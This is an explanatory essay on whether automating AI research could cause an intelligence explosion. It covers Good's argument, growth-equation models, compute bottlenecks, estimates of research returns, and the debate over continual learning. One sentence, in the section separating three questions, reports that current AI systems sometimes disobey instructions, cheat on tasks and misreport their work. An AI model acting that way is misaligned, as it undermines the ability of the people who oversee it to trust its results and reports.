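# Continual learning and the question of an AI intelligence explosion

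## The intelligence explosion hypothesis and how today's models learn

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI progress keeps accelerating because AI systems are improving AI. Researchers often discuss it together with recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems design and build their own successors with little or no human work. People disagree about whether RSI would lead to an explosion, and the question has become more pressing since mid-2025 because AI systems now do a good part of the research work inside the companies that build them.

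### Good's argument and its current form

The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

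Good makes two assumptions in this passage. The first is that the machine is general, since by definition it beats people at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. The second is that designers improve faster than better machines become harder to design, without which the explosion does not follow. Good also supposed that the builders would need to understand much more about the human brain or human thought. He spent a large part of the paper on how brains store meaning and memories, since the machine would need both. AI developers mostly trained large networks on data instead, and memory is one of the places where their systems still differ most from people.

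The fullest recent statement of the hypothesis is *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 28 September 2026), which defines an explosion as a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI, that packs years of advances into months or less. The more than 20 signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They wrote in a personal capacity, as Stan (2026) reported in *The window for action may close*. A mild speed-up would not meet their definition, and Chan, Winter and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet worked out how to measure an explosion precisely.

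Their argument assumes less than Good's, because the AI only has to take over AI research and development, not surpass people at everything. They focus on software, meaning the data, algorithms, code and procedures that go into a model, because a company can put a better model to work on research almost at once, while better chips require years of manufacturing and construction. As AI systems get better and faster at AI research, they add to the effective research workforce, which then builds better AI systems, and the cycle repeats.

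Chan and colleagues estimate the size of this workforce from the number of tokens it could generate (a token is a word or a piece of one). OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In a benchmark of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about 20 million researchers, and a factor of ten either way gives a range from 2 million to 200 million. Leading companies employ thousands of researchers. Chan and colleagues assume that an expert-level system would need about as much computing power to run as today's systems, and they count all of OpenAI's capacity for running models, including whatever now serves customers. Even after a large correction for both, the workforce would be enormous, though its members might well duplicate one another's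 work.

It would also grow. Chan and colleagues cite a finding that the price of running a model at a given level of ability has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. At those rates, a hundredfold gain takes between eight months and a little over two years. Part of the fall came from better hardware, so software alone would need longer. They also describe several things that could slow progress. Ideas get harder to find, experiments need computing power, models need data, some tasks may resist automation, and some steps take time, such as training runs that can last three months or more. They conclude that the available evidence, which they call preliminary and sometimes mixed, is consistent with a software-driven explosion.

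Many people in the field hold some version of this view. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They trace the widespread expectation that AI will surpass every earlier technological revolution to this feedback loop. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, think that AI able to speed up research could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. Chan and colleagues are more cautious about progress outside AI, because laboratory experiments, supply chains and regulation would still take time.

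### How developers make a model

A large language model is a neural network, a huge collection of simple, connected units. Each connection has a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one unit's activity affects another. The weights start out random and come to store what the network learns in training.

Training begins with pretraining. The developer runs an enormous amount of text through the network, much of it from the internet, and has the network predict each token from the ones before it. At every position, the network assigns a probability p to the token that actually comes next, and the training program computes a penalty of −log p, which is close to zero when p is high and large when p is low. The program then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the penalty. After trillions of tokens, the network can write fluently and has a great deal of general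 knowledge.

Reinforcement learning (RL) comes next. Since 2024, developers have used it mostly on checkable tasks, which a program can score automatically and reliably, such as writing formal proofs or code that has tests. For example, a developer might have a thousand copies of the model each try to add the same missing feature to their own copy of a piece of software, then run the tests on every result. The training program then adjusts the weights to make the steps in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. Developers also train on human ratings, largely to make the model behave acceptably.

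In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Dwarkesh Patel says AI companies are currently betting on RL at a vast scale, with millions of checkable tasks in thousands of practice environments. He estimates that the models' sample efficiency in training, meaning how much they improve from each example or attempt, is about a millionth of a person's. This inefficiency is less of a problem because a company pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions.

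After release, a model's weights stop changing, and every user gets the same ones. Telling the model that it did a good job does not alter them, as the AI news site Transformer explains in *Teaching AI to learn*.

### What a model picks up in a session and then loses

A model can still adapt a good deal within a session. It computes each new token from the whole exchange so far, up to a maximum length called the context window, so a correction in the third message affects the tenth answer. This adaptation to the input, which leaves the weights unchanged, is called in-context learning.

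Patel gave an everyday example in a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). Patel would ask a model to draft an essay passage by passage, and its suggestions for the first few paragraphs would be bad. Once Patel had rewritten a paragraph from scratch and pasted it in, the suggestions for the next one became good. The improvement was lost when the session ended, because the lesson existed only as text in the input. A new session starts with a new input and the same weights.

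Developers reduce this loss by saving information as text. A program can condense a long session into a summary, or keep text files and insert them into later sessions, which is how most memory features work, according to Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms*. These methods preserve only what a person or program has written down. Patel found that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, would undo an improvement that had taken a long time to reach because the summary had left out the reason for it.

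The obvious remedy is to keep training the model after its release on what it encounters, but adjusting the weights for new material tends to overwrite what they already stored. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting and first saw it in small networks more than 35 years ago. Continual learning means that a model makes lasting improvements from its experience after release without losing what it already knew. Several methods might achieve this, though a model might not need any of them if its context window grew long enough to hold, say, an employee's first six months on the job.

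### Two loops

Two feedback loops could drive an intelligence explosion. In the research loop, better AI does better AI research, which yields better AI. Chan and colleagues describe this mechanism, which developed from Good's idea. In the deployment loop, AI gains experience by working, the experience improves the model, and people give the better model more work.

Patel's June 2025 essay described the deployment loop as a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion". A person who spends a year as an accountant learns accountancy, but copies of one model could work in every office at once and pool what they learned, so a single system would in effect be learning every job in the economy. Patel thought such a system might become a superintelligence quite quickly, even if nobody found a better algorithm.

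The deployment loop requires some form of continual learning, because the experience has to get back into the model. The research loop could in principle work without it, because each cycle produces a newly trained model and the old model's weights can stay fixed. But people get better at research by doing it, so it is far from obvious that AI with frozen weights could take over all of the work.

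### Three questions that people often merge

The claim that AI is now improving itself can mean at least three things, and people often present evidence for one as evidence for the others.

One question is whether AI speeds up AI research. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, AI's share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026, and the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. These figures don't measure how much sooner results arrive, which also depends on the work that AI cannot yet do. Chan and colleagues note that current systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misreport what they have done, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve.

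Another question is whether the speed-up sustains itself, so that progress keeps accelerating without outside growth in human labour or computing power. A tool that doubled every researcher's output once would double the pace of progress but not keep raising it. For the pace to keep rising, the AI workforce must grow faster than new ideas get harder to find. The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, accepts that AI already helps to improve AI but denies that current data point to a runaway. Chan and colleagues also do not think that the gains have reached the necessary threshold, though they expect newer systems to be approaching it. High ability does not settle this question, which is about the pace of progress. As the economics writer Noah Smith observed on Noahpinion in November 2026, in about three years models went from failing at simple addition to solving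 problems that no mathematician had been able to solve, and people do not count that as an explosion.

The remaining question is whether the loop produces general ability. Good's definition included generality, but a loop that starts from skill at AI research is not guaranteed to produce it. In AI research, an agent can change something, run a test and see the result quickly. In biology, as Chan and colleagues point out, feedback may be slow, noisy or expensive. They allow that systems could become superhuman at mathematics or hacking long before they are superhuman at everything. An explosion confined to such fields would still matter a great deal, but it would differ from the one Good had in mind.

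As of December 2026, the strongest models are very capable. In November, Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in the newsletter issue *AI #196*. A week later, in *AI #197*, Mowshowitz judged OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, more intelligent than its predecessor but in many ways less useful.

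There are two readings of this record. On the substantive reading, training on checkable tasks has produced general problem-solving ability, which will carry over to work that nobody can score automatically. On the superficial reading, the gains are mostly skills that developers have built in one at a time, through practice in purpose-built environments. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025) describes the companies' method in similar terms.

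## When AI research done by AI speeds up and when it slows down

A single equation can model the opposing effects of a growing AI workforce and ideas that get harder to find. The economist Charles I. Jones proposed such an equation in 1995 to explain long-run economic growth, and several recent models of an intelligence explosion adapt it, according to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought.

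### The growth equation

Let A stand for software efficiency, meaning how much a given amount of computing power achieves with current algorithms. If a new method reaches the same ability with half the computation, A doubles. Let S stand for research effort and g for the growth rate of A. Then

g = θ · S^λ · A^(−β)

The constant θ only sets the scale. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Jones lets λ be 1 or less, because people working at the same time duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as A grows. At β = 0.5, the same team makes progress half as fast after A quadruples.

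Each doubling of S multiplies g by 2^λ, and each doubling of A divides it by 2^β. So progress stays at a steady pace when A doubles λ/β times for every doubling of S. This ratio, r, is called the returns to research. Ho and Whitfill (2025) illustrate it in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. If doubling the number of researchers doubles software efficiency, r is 1, and if it quadruples efficiency, r is 2.

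Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on those computers, so S is proportional to A. (This assumes that the gains make models cheaper to run and not only cheaper to train.) Putting A in place of S gives

g ∝ A^λ · A^(−β) = A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, r exceeds 1 and each improvement brings the next one sooner. If r is below 1, progress slows even though no human delays it. In this model, Good's intelligence explosion happens only if r is high enough.

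### Two cases close to the threshold

If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, then r is 1.2 and λ − β is 0.1. Each doubling of A multiplies g by 2^0.1, or about 1.07, so each doubling takes about 0.93 times as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings together take 1 + 0.93 + 0.93² + … ≈ 15 times as long as the first, so if the first takes six months, they all fit into about seven and a half years.

Swapping the two exponents lowers r to 0.83. Progress continues, but each doubling takes 1.07 times as long as the one before, and the total time grows without limit.

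The accelerating and slowing cases look much alike for a long while. Ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold gain, take 7.5 times as long as the first doubling in the accelerating case and 14 times as long in the slowing one. If the first doubling takes six months, the ten take a little under four years in the accelerating case and seven years in the slowing one.

The length of the first doubling can matter more than whether later doublings get faster or slower. If full automation cut the first doubling from six months to one, even the slowing case would produce the thousandfold gain in 14 months, compared with five years at the old steady pace. That arguably meets Chan and colleagues' definition, years of advances in months, even though r is below 1. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* treats the initial speed-up and r as separate parameters.

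Nobody expects growth in the accelerating case to become infinite. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if the generation time, the time one trip round the loop takes, shrinks towards zero. In the example above, a doubling takes three months after ten doublings, about as long as some training runs. To speed up further, developers would need to improve a model without a long new run. The paper also describes a middle case, in which g rises with the logarithm of A. Growth is then faster than exponential but never reaches infinity at a finite date.

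The equation may also understate what could happen, because it counts only efficiency. It describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, but AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

### How fast ideas get harder to find

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the case for an intelligence explosion is weakest in its assumptions about growth. Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but questions the growth assumed to follow. He compares later progress to fishing in a deep pond, where the easy fish are caught first and each later catch takes longer. US regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised spending on agricultural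 research by over 60% while growth in crop yields fell.

Thorstad also argues that an intelligence explosion requires fast growth to last through several orders of magnitude. A famous 1960 model fitted to past population figures implied an infinite world population by 2026, but forecasters now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Thorstad considers sustained acceleration an extraordinary claim that requires correspondingly strong evidence.

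Thorstad's main example from computing is Moore's law, the doubling of chip density about every two years. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that sustaining this rate takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* disputes the paper's general conclusion but treats chips as perhaps its most compelling evidence.

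But the same figures give a high r, about 5. From 1971 to 2014, density doubled about 21 times while research effort rose eighteenfold, or a little over four doublings. Although research productivity fell steeply, progress would have accelerated sharply if the number of chip researchers had grown in proportion to chip density. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) makes the general point that each improvement can take more work while progress still speeds up in calendar time.

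Diminishing returns, which almost everyone in the debate accepts, don't settle whether AI research done by AI speeds up or slows down. Thorstad's claim, as a footnote in the paper makes clear, is about what a fixed amount of research input produces, but in the research loop the input grows. Thorstad's demand for evidence that growth will last is harder to answer, because an r measured on past progress may not hold after a thousandfold more progress.

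### When AI does only part of the research

The derivation assumed that AI does everything. Suppose instead that AI speeds up a share s of the work by a factor k and people do the rest at their old pace. A project that used to take one unit of time now takes (1 − s) + s/k, so the overall speed-up is

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

If AI does 80% of the research work ten times faster, the overall speedup is 1/(0.2 + 0.08), or about 3.6 times. Infinitely fast AI would raise it only to 5 times, because the remaining 20% would take as long as before.

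The loop also weakens, because after the tenfold gain AI's part takes only 0.08 of the remaining 0.28 units of time, or 29%. Making the AI 1% faster now makes research only 0.29% faster, so research accelerates only if 0.29·λ exceeds β, which requires r above 3.5. If AI then becomes ten times faster again at the same tasks, its part shrinks to 4% of the time and r has to exceed 26. A loop that covers most but not all of the work therefore weakens as AI improves, unless AI keeps taking over more tasks.

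*AI and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) applies the same reasoning to the whole economy, where slow human tasks are the weak links in a chain. Jones, who has been on leave from Stanford to work at Anthropic since June 2026, thinks weak links will delay AI's effects but not cancel them. US income per head has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, and Jones thinks growth could exceed 5% if AI eventually automated nearly all the weak links.

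The usual reply is that the share of automated work keeps rising. Automating 95% of the work allows a speedup of at most 20 times, and automating 99% allows at most 100 times, so the last few percent matter enormously. Whether AI can do them is a separate dispute. Partial automation already seems to raise productivity. In a research note for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Thomas Kwa starts from Anthropic's report that contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. Under standard economic assumptions, he argues, coding agents alone have more than doubled what an individual researcher there gets done, which is a large gain but far less than eightfold.

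Software can also have weak links. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), led by METR's Tom Cunningham, considers a model that depends on two algorithms, only one of which AI is good at improving. Progress surges until the other algorithm accounts for nearly all the compute used, and then it stalls. Some components also have little room to improve. Code that already uses a chip at 50% efficiency can become at most twice as efficient.

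To test how much agents gain from a bigger budget, METR had an agent speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that enthusiasts compete to train as quickly as possible. The first improvements cost little, but the gains roughly levelled off once spending reached the low thousands of dollars, well before the gains from human labour did. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such an agent to a robot that helps to pick apples. The robot soon strips the fruit within reach, and more hours of picking add little. The curve comes from a single run on one small task, and a better model's gains might level off at a higher point, but it directly shows how quickly the gains from extra AI effort can shrink.

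### Computing power as a second input

Research also needs experiments, which require chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went into experiments rather than final training runs. If the number of AI researchers grows a thousandfold and the number of chips does not, most of those researchers could end up waiting to run experiments.

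How serious this is depends on how easily thinking can replace experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. Suppose labour and computing power start equally important, and labour then grows a thousandfold while computing power stays fixed. With an elasticity of 2, research effort rises about 270-fold. With an elasticity of 1, it rises 32-fold, and the loop accelerates only if r exceeds 2. With an elasticity of 0.5, it less than doubles, and no value of r can keep the loop accelerating for long.

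Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They fitted two versions of the model, using differences in the relative prices of researchers and computing power to see how readily companies swap one for the other. In their paper with Cunningham, they call the findings inconclusive.

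Ho and Whitfill think the debate needs experiments. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could randomly give teams different amounts of labour and computing power, perhaps using AI labour to save money. An even cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

Studies that Cunningham and colleagues cite estimate that pretraining algorithms improve 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest, which suggests that many improvements help only in bigger training runs. If computing power stopped growing, such improvements would soon stop helping. But researchers may have found algorithms that suit big runs because their companies kept making runs bigger. With a fixed number of chips, AI researchers might look for algorithms that don't need bigger runs.

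Computing power will also grow, because better models bring in revenue and investment that buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues show that this strengthens the feedback loop. This route is slower, and politics can block it. They cite at least 20 US data center projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026 after local opposition.

### Estimates of r

When progress is steady, r equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that effort has roughly tripled each year, because staff at leading companies has grown two- to threefold a year and the supply of AI chips about 3.3-fold. They collect published estimates of efficiency growth. Dividing the logarithm of each estimate by the logarithm of 3 gives the r it implies.

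| What the estimate covers | Gain in efficiency per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of small models | 1.5× | 0.4 |
| Pretraining of the largest models | 2.5× | 0.8 |
| Pretraining, 2024 estimate | 3× | 1.0 |
| All stages of training, 2025 estimate | 3.5× | 1.1 |
| All stages of training, 2026 estimate | 10× | 2.1 |

The estimates fall on both sides of the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues use the middle row, which puts r at 1. They note that research effort is probably growing faster now, because OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If efficiency has not sped up to match, the current r is lower than the table implies. These figures all come from a period when people did most of the research, and nobody knows whether the same r would apply to AI researchers.

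### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues then ask how close today's partly automated loop is to sustaining itself. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score. Past models suggest that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. With r at 1, the next doubling comes as quickly as the last only if those 4.5 points double research effort, which means each point must raise effort by roughly 15%.

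To estimate the actual gain per point, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025 when measured gains from AI coding tools were still close to zero, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. In a survey Anthropic published in April 2026, its technical staff estimated that Claude sped up their work about fourfold. Spread over 16 points, that is a speed-up of 9% per point, a little over half the strength required for the loop. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, but also that the gain per point has been rising.

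The answer depends heavily on the inputs. If only the efficiency growth changed, to the 2026 estimate in the last row of the table, the loop would already be above the threshold. With a twofold speed-up instead of a fourfold one, it would be at about 28% of the threshold. METR's own survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4-fold to twofold, and a 1.4-fold gain would put the loop at 14% of the threshold.

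Ramez Naam's estimate from September 2026 is lower. He calculated that the loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which puts it at 10% to 20% of the threshold. Cunningham's method gives about the same result when it uses the low end of METR's survey, so much of the disagreement may be about how much AI speeds researchers up.

In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam relies on data from inside OpenAI, where models needed human help on much shorter research tasks than coding benchmarks would suggest. Naam reports that OpenAI's token use per researcher grew 124-fold, while experiments per researcher grew only 1.6-fold. If the number of experiments grew as a fixed power of token use, the exponent would be about 0.1, and doubling the experiments would take around a thousand times the tokens.

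That comparison is weaker than it looks, because it could reflect a shortage of computing power as easily as poor returns to AI labour. The number of experiments depends on the chips available for them, and extra tokens might go into choosing better experiments or into work unrelated to experiments.

In a follow-up, Naam points out that Chan and colleagues assume that doubling research labour multiplies the rate of software progress by about 2.6, which corresponds to a λ of 1.4, above the limit of 1 in Jones's model. Naam finds that in the clearest experiments with larger teams of agents, gains on hard problems grew at most logarithmically with the number of agents. With such returns, the loop eventually slows down for any β above zero, because a logarithm grows more slowly than any positive power. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* similarly predicts that developers will get more repetition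 as they put more agents and computing power into a problem.

The obvious counterexample is the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics that OpenAI solved with around 10,000 agents in an 88-hour run. Naam answers that we can't tell from the number of agents how much the last 9,000 contributed. A better reply is that research includes many separate problems as well as a few hard ones. Naam accepts that more agents solve many problems faster, and the growth equation can count that as research effort. The loop also makes each new generation of agents more capable, in addition to providing more copies. Naam calls the 5-to-10-fold estimate tentative and expects to revise it as new data come in.

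In a November 2026 post on Silicon Continent, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of it costs more than the last, according to Smith (2026) in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* They also fitted an economic model of RSI and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely. In the growth equation, their finding is that β is above zero. As with chips, that rules out an explosion only if β is also larger than λ. Their cost figures do show how much of the recent acceleration came from higher spending, which matters because a self-sustaining loop would have to speed up without a growing budget.

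Patel, whom Smith places on the other side of the debate, expects far more research effort. Today's AIs work at about ten times human speed and could work nights and weekends, so Patel estimates that each automated researcher would produce about 50 times a person's weekly output. That would be a large one-time increase in S, which would make the first doublings much shorter but would not change r.

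In July 2026, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham gave their own reading of the paper in a short METR note, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They list several ways an acceleration could fizzle out, find no overwhelming evidence for any of them, and conclude that they cannot rule out a rapid and extended acceleration. They write that the most uncertain link is how much a more capable model speeds up algorithmic progress. METR has since tried to measure this inside Anthropic.

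### A loop that improves only some abilities

All of these calculations treat ability as a single quantity. Cunningham and colleagues also model two separate abilities, a narrow one to improve algorithms and a broad one to do the work that the rest of the economy needs. Only the narrow ability feeds back into research, so the loop could accelerate for a long time while broad ability lagged behind, for example because broad ability depends on data that better algorithms cannot supply. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one in the near term, concentrated in software, games, mathematics and other work with quick, reliable checks.

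They also describe how a narrow acceleration might become a broad one. While working to improve benchmark scores, a system might discover highly sample-efficient algorithms that let a model update its weights during deployment. A research loop that began with checkable tasks would then have produced a model that could learn the uncheckable ones on the job.

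## The argument that AI must learn on the job

Dwarkesh Patel made the best-known case that AI cannot replace most workers until it learns on the job, as people do. He made it in two essays, *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* in June 2025 and a follow-up that December. Patel uses AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean something like AI that could completely automate 95% of knowledge work.

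### What a worker gains from experience

Patel had spent more than a hundred hours building small language model tools for the podcast. They rewrote automatic transcripts to make them readable, picked out clips to post and helped to draft essays. These short tasks, with text as both input and output, should suit a language model, but Patel rated the results five out of ten. The score never rose, because users could rewrite the instructions but could not give the model general feedback that would make it better the following month. Patel's human editors had become very good, mostly by noticing small things and thinking hard about what the audience liked. Patel concluded that people are useful mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and improve with practice, and that raw intelligence matters less.

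Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, told Patel that even if AI progress stalled completely, companies could collect enough data on white-collar tasks to automate them within five years. But Patel thought that if progress stopped in June 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. Claude 4 Opus could rewrite a transcript, but it could not learn Patel's preferences over time, so Patel still paid a person to do the rewriting.

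Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, agreed that learning on the job is very useful and that the models of 2025 would not automate most office work. But Greenblatt thought other weaknesses held them back on most tasks. In software engineering, they could not match a person given three hours because they worked poorly on their own or got confused. Models have since become much better at long tasks. If Greenblatt was right about 2025, Patel's premise may now be closer to the truth, because missing experience should explain a larger share of the remaining failures as general ability improves.

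The premise also holds better for some jobs than for others. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, suggested that Patel is an exceptional performer whose work is unusually hard to automate, and that most hours of white-collar work don't depend on this kind of accumulated knowledge. Mowshowitz also thought the comparison with employees unfair, because people are expensive to train. An American doctor needs a college degree, four years of medical school and a subsidised residency, while hardly any company has made a comparable investment in training a model for one job. Mowshowitz accepted Claude's estimate that people spend one hour learning for every two hours working, and that a little less than half of the learning happens on the job. If that guess is roughly right, developers could in principle teach a model more than half of what a worker learns before the model starts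 the job.

### Always the first day

Patel's claim that a model starts every session afresh has held up well. In August 2026 Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who founded Oxford's former Future of Humanity Institute, saw the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement but said that AI still could not learn continually. He compared using it to working with a brilliant, well-educated recruit who is always on the first day of the job, as The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reported. Andrew Lampinen's May 2026 essay for Infinite Faculty, *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, describes a growing sense that continual learning is one of the areas where people are furthest ahead of AI.

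According to Snorkel AI, a company that sells training data and helped to publicise a test called Continual Learning Bench, a coding agent that explores a body of code in one session explores it all over again in the next. A person stops exploring after a task or two, once they have a rough mental map. Agents repeat this work even though written records should help most in software, where nearly everything that matters is already text.

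### Whether notes can carry a skill

Patel's best-known example is about a child learning the saxophone. Normally the child blows into the instrument, listens and adjusts. Patel asks readers to imagine a teacher who instead sends each student away at the first mistake and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker without any practice. Nobody would learn the saxophone this way, however good the notes became, but Patel thinks this is the only way users can teach a model.

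Developers can also give a released model more RL, but somebody has to build a practice environment for each skill, which no one had to do for Patel's editors. Patel considered whether a smarter model could take a user's general feedback, invent its own practice problems and train on them. Patel thought this sounded very hard and did not know how well it would work across different kinds of tasks.

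The saxophone example favours Patel's argument. Notes fail a beginner partly because playing depends on breath, lips and fingers that the beginner has not trained, and partly because nobody can absorb a thousand pages before a first attempt. By contrast, a model that reads notes on a company's house style can already write, and its input can hold hundreds of thousands of tokens or more. Mowshowitz adds that the user can restart the model from the same state as many times as necessary, and so can keep testing the notes until they work. The model can also write programs to do what it cannot do itself. Mowshowitz was confident that, with enough work, he could program a robot to play the saxophone almost perfectly.

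Patel's essay drafts support the same point, since one rewritten paragraph in the input showed enough of Patel's taste to improve the next suggestion. Mowshowitz asked why a user could not start each session with a set of such examples. Mowshowitz also suggested that a programmer could keep Claude Code from undoing an improvement by explaining the reason for it in a code comment, as people do for one another, but did not know whether this worked yet.

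A harder problem for notes is that somebody must recognise a detail as important before writing it down, and experienced workers often cannot say what they are responding to. Patel expected summaries to be especially brittle outside software because so much of what workers know there is tacit.

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks Patel is asking for the wrong thing. In *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning* (2025), he argues that language-model systems will learn continually but not in the way people do. He compares AI development to aviation, saying that companies are trying to get from the Wright brothers' aeroplane to a Boeing 737 as fast as possible and are no longer trying to build a bird. He calls continual learning the ultimate "nerd snipe", a puzzle so attractive that it draws researchers away from simpler work. If developers keep scaling up their systems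 and giving them more context, he expects the result to be indistinguishable from human learning.

Lambert's evidence was thin, mostly the observation that ChatGPT's memory feature had become far better and that models pick up subtle context quickly. Snorkel's account of coding agents shows that the problem persisted into 2026, but it also partly supports Lambert, because leaving earlier material in the model's input still beat more elaborate memory systems. *Prosaic Continual Learning* (2026) goes further and argues that context and written memory can replace weight changes for most practical purposes.

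How much notes can convey therefore depends on the model that reads them. Patel's claim is strongest for physical skills and fine perceptual judgements, and weakest for preferences, procedures and facts about a company, which make up much of what a new office worker must learn.

### Tasks that nobody will train for

In the December essay, Patel described a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist, who expected AI progress to take a long time, had recently been looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or just looked like one. The AI researcher answered that image classification was a textbook deep learning problem and that training a model for it would be easy.

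Patel thought that this answer missed what makes a worker valuable. Training one classifier is easy, but each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and the biologist will soon have some other small task. A separate training pipeline for each laboratory and task would cost more than it saved, whereas a new employee learns from a colleague's explanation and applies it to the next slide. Patel estimated that a worker does a hundred tasks a day that need judgement and knowledge picked up on the job. These tasks differ between people and from one day to the next, so training an AI on a fixed list of skills could not automate even one job.

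Patel's second example is robotics. With very little training, people can do useful work by operating existing robots remotely, so the hardware is already good enough. Yet developers have to collect data in a thousand different homes to teach robots to pick up dishes or fold laundry.

Critics mostly do not dispute this description of work, but they question whether every local task needs its own training. A sufficiently general model might read the laboratory's instructions, look at a few labelled slides in its input and classify the rest, with no change to its weights. Whether it could depends on how widely its existing skills carry over, and the skills of better models may carry over more widely than those of the models Patel was using.

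A reader commenting on a copy of an August 2025 post by the AI researcher Beren Millidge gave a more ambitious reply. Companies find a valuable skill that models lack, build data and environments to teach it, and include them in the next big training run. They could repeat this until they had automated most jobs within about a decade, even if models still learned far less efficiently than a brain. The commenter thought that models already carried skills over to some unfamiliar tasks, citing Claude's progress at Pokémon, apparently without training on the game. After enough varied training, a model might need less and less practice for each new task, until a few examples were enough. The commenter added that AI was also starting to automate the process of finding and teaching new skills.

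The commenter did not claim to know whether this was right, and asked for figures on what it would cost to train models for every major job the way they were being trained for mathematics and coding. The cost would hardly matter for the macrophage task, because nobody is going to build a training environment for one laboratory's slides. The pipeline can prepare a model for that kind of task only if training on other tasks carries over.

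Patel also argued that AI as capable as highly skilled immigrants, who find work quickly in a new country, should be even easier to hire. It could read a company's messages and files in minutes, and a firm could copy an AI worker it had already vetted. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and Patel estimated that AI companies' revenue in December 2025 was about four orders of magnitude below what it would be if models could do that work. A reader of the Dwarkesh Podcast pointed out that low revenue can have another cause. Programmers got far more value from Claude through Claude Code than through a chat window, but building that tool took serious engineering. Without it, Patel's reasoning would have led to the conclusion that the models were useless for coding, and other jobs may still lack an equivalent tool.

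### The dilemma about training

In December 2025 Patel used these premises to pose a dilemma for anyone who expected AGI soon and also approved of how companies were training their models. A supply chain of firms was building RL environments to teach models to use a web browser or to make financial models in Excel. Patel argued that if models will soon learn on the job by themselves, this work is pointless, and if they won't, AGI is not near, since people can start work without first rehearsing every piece of software they might use.

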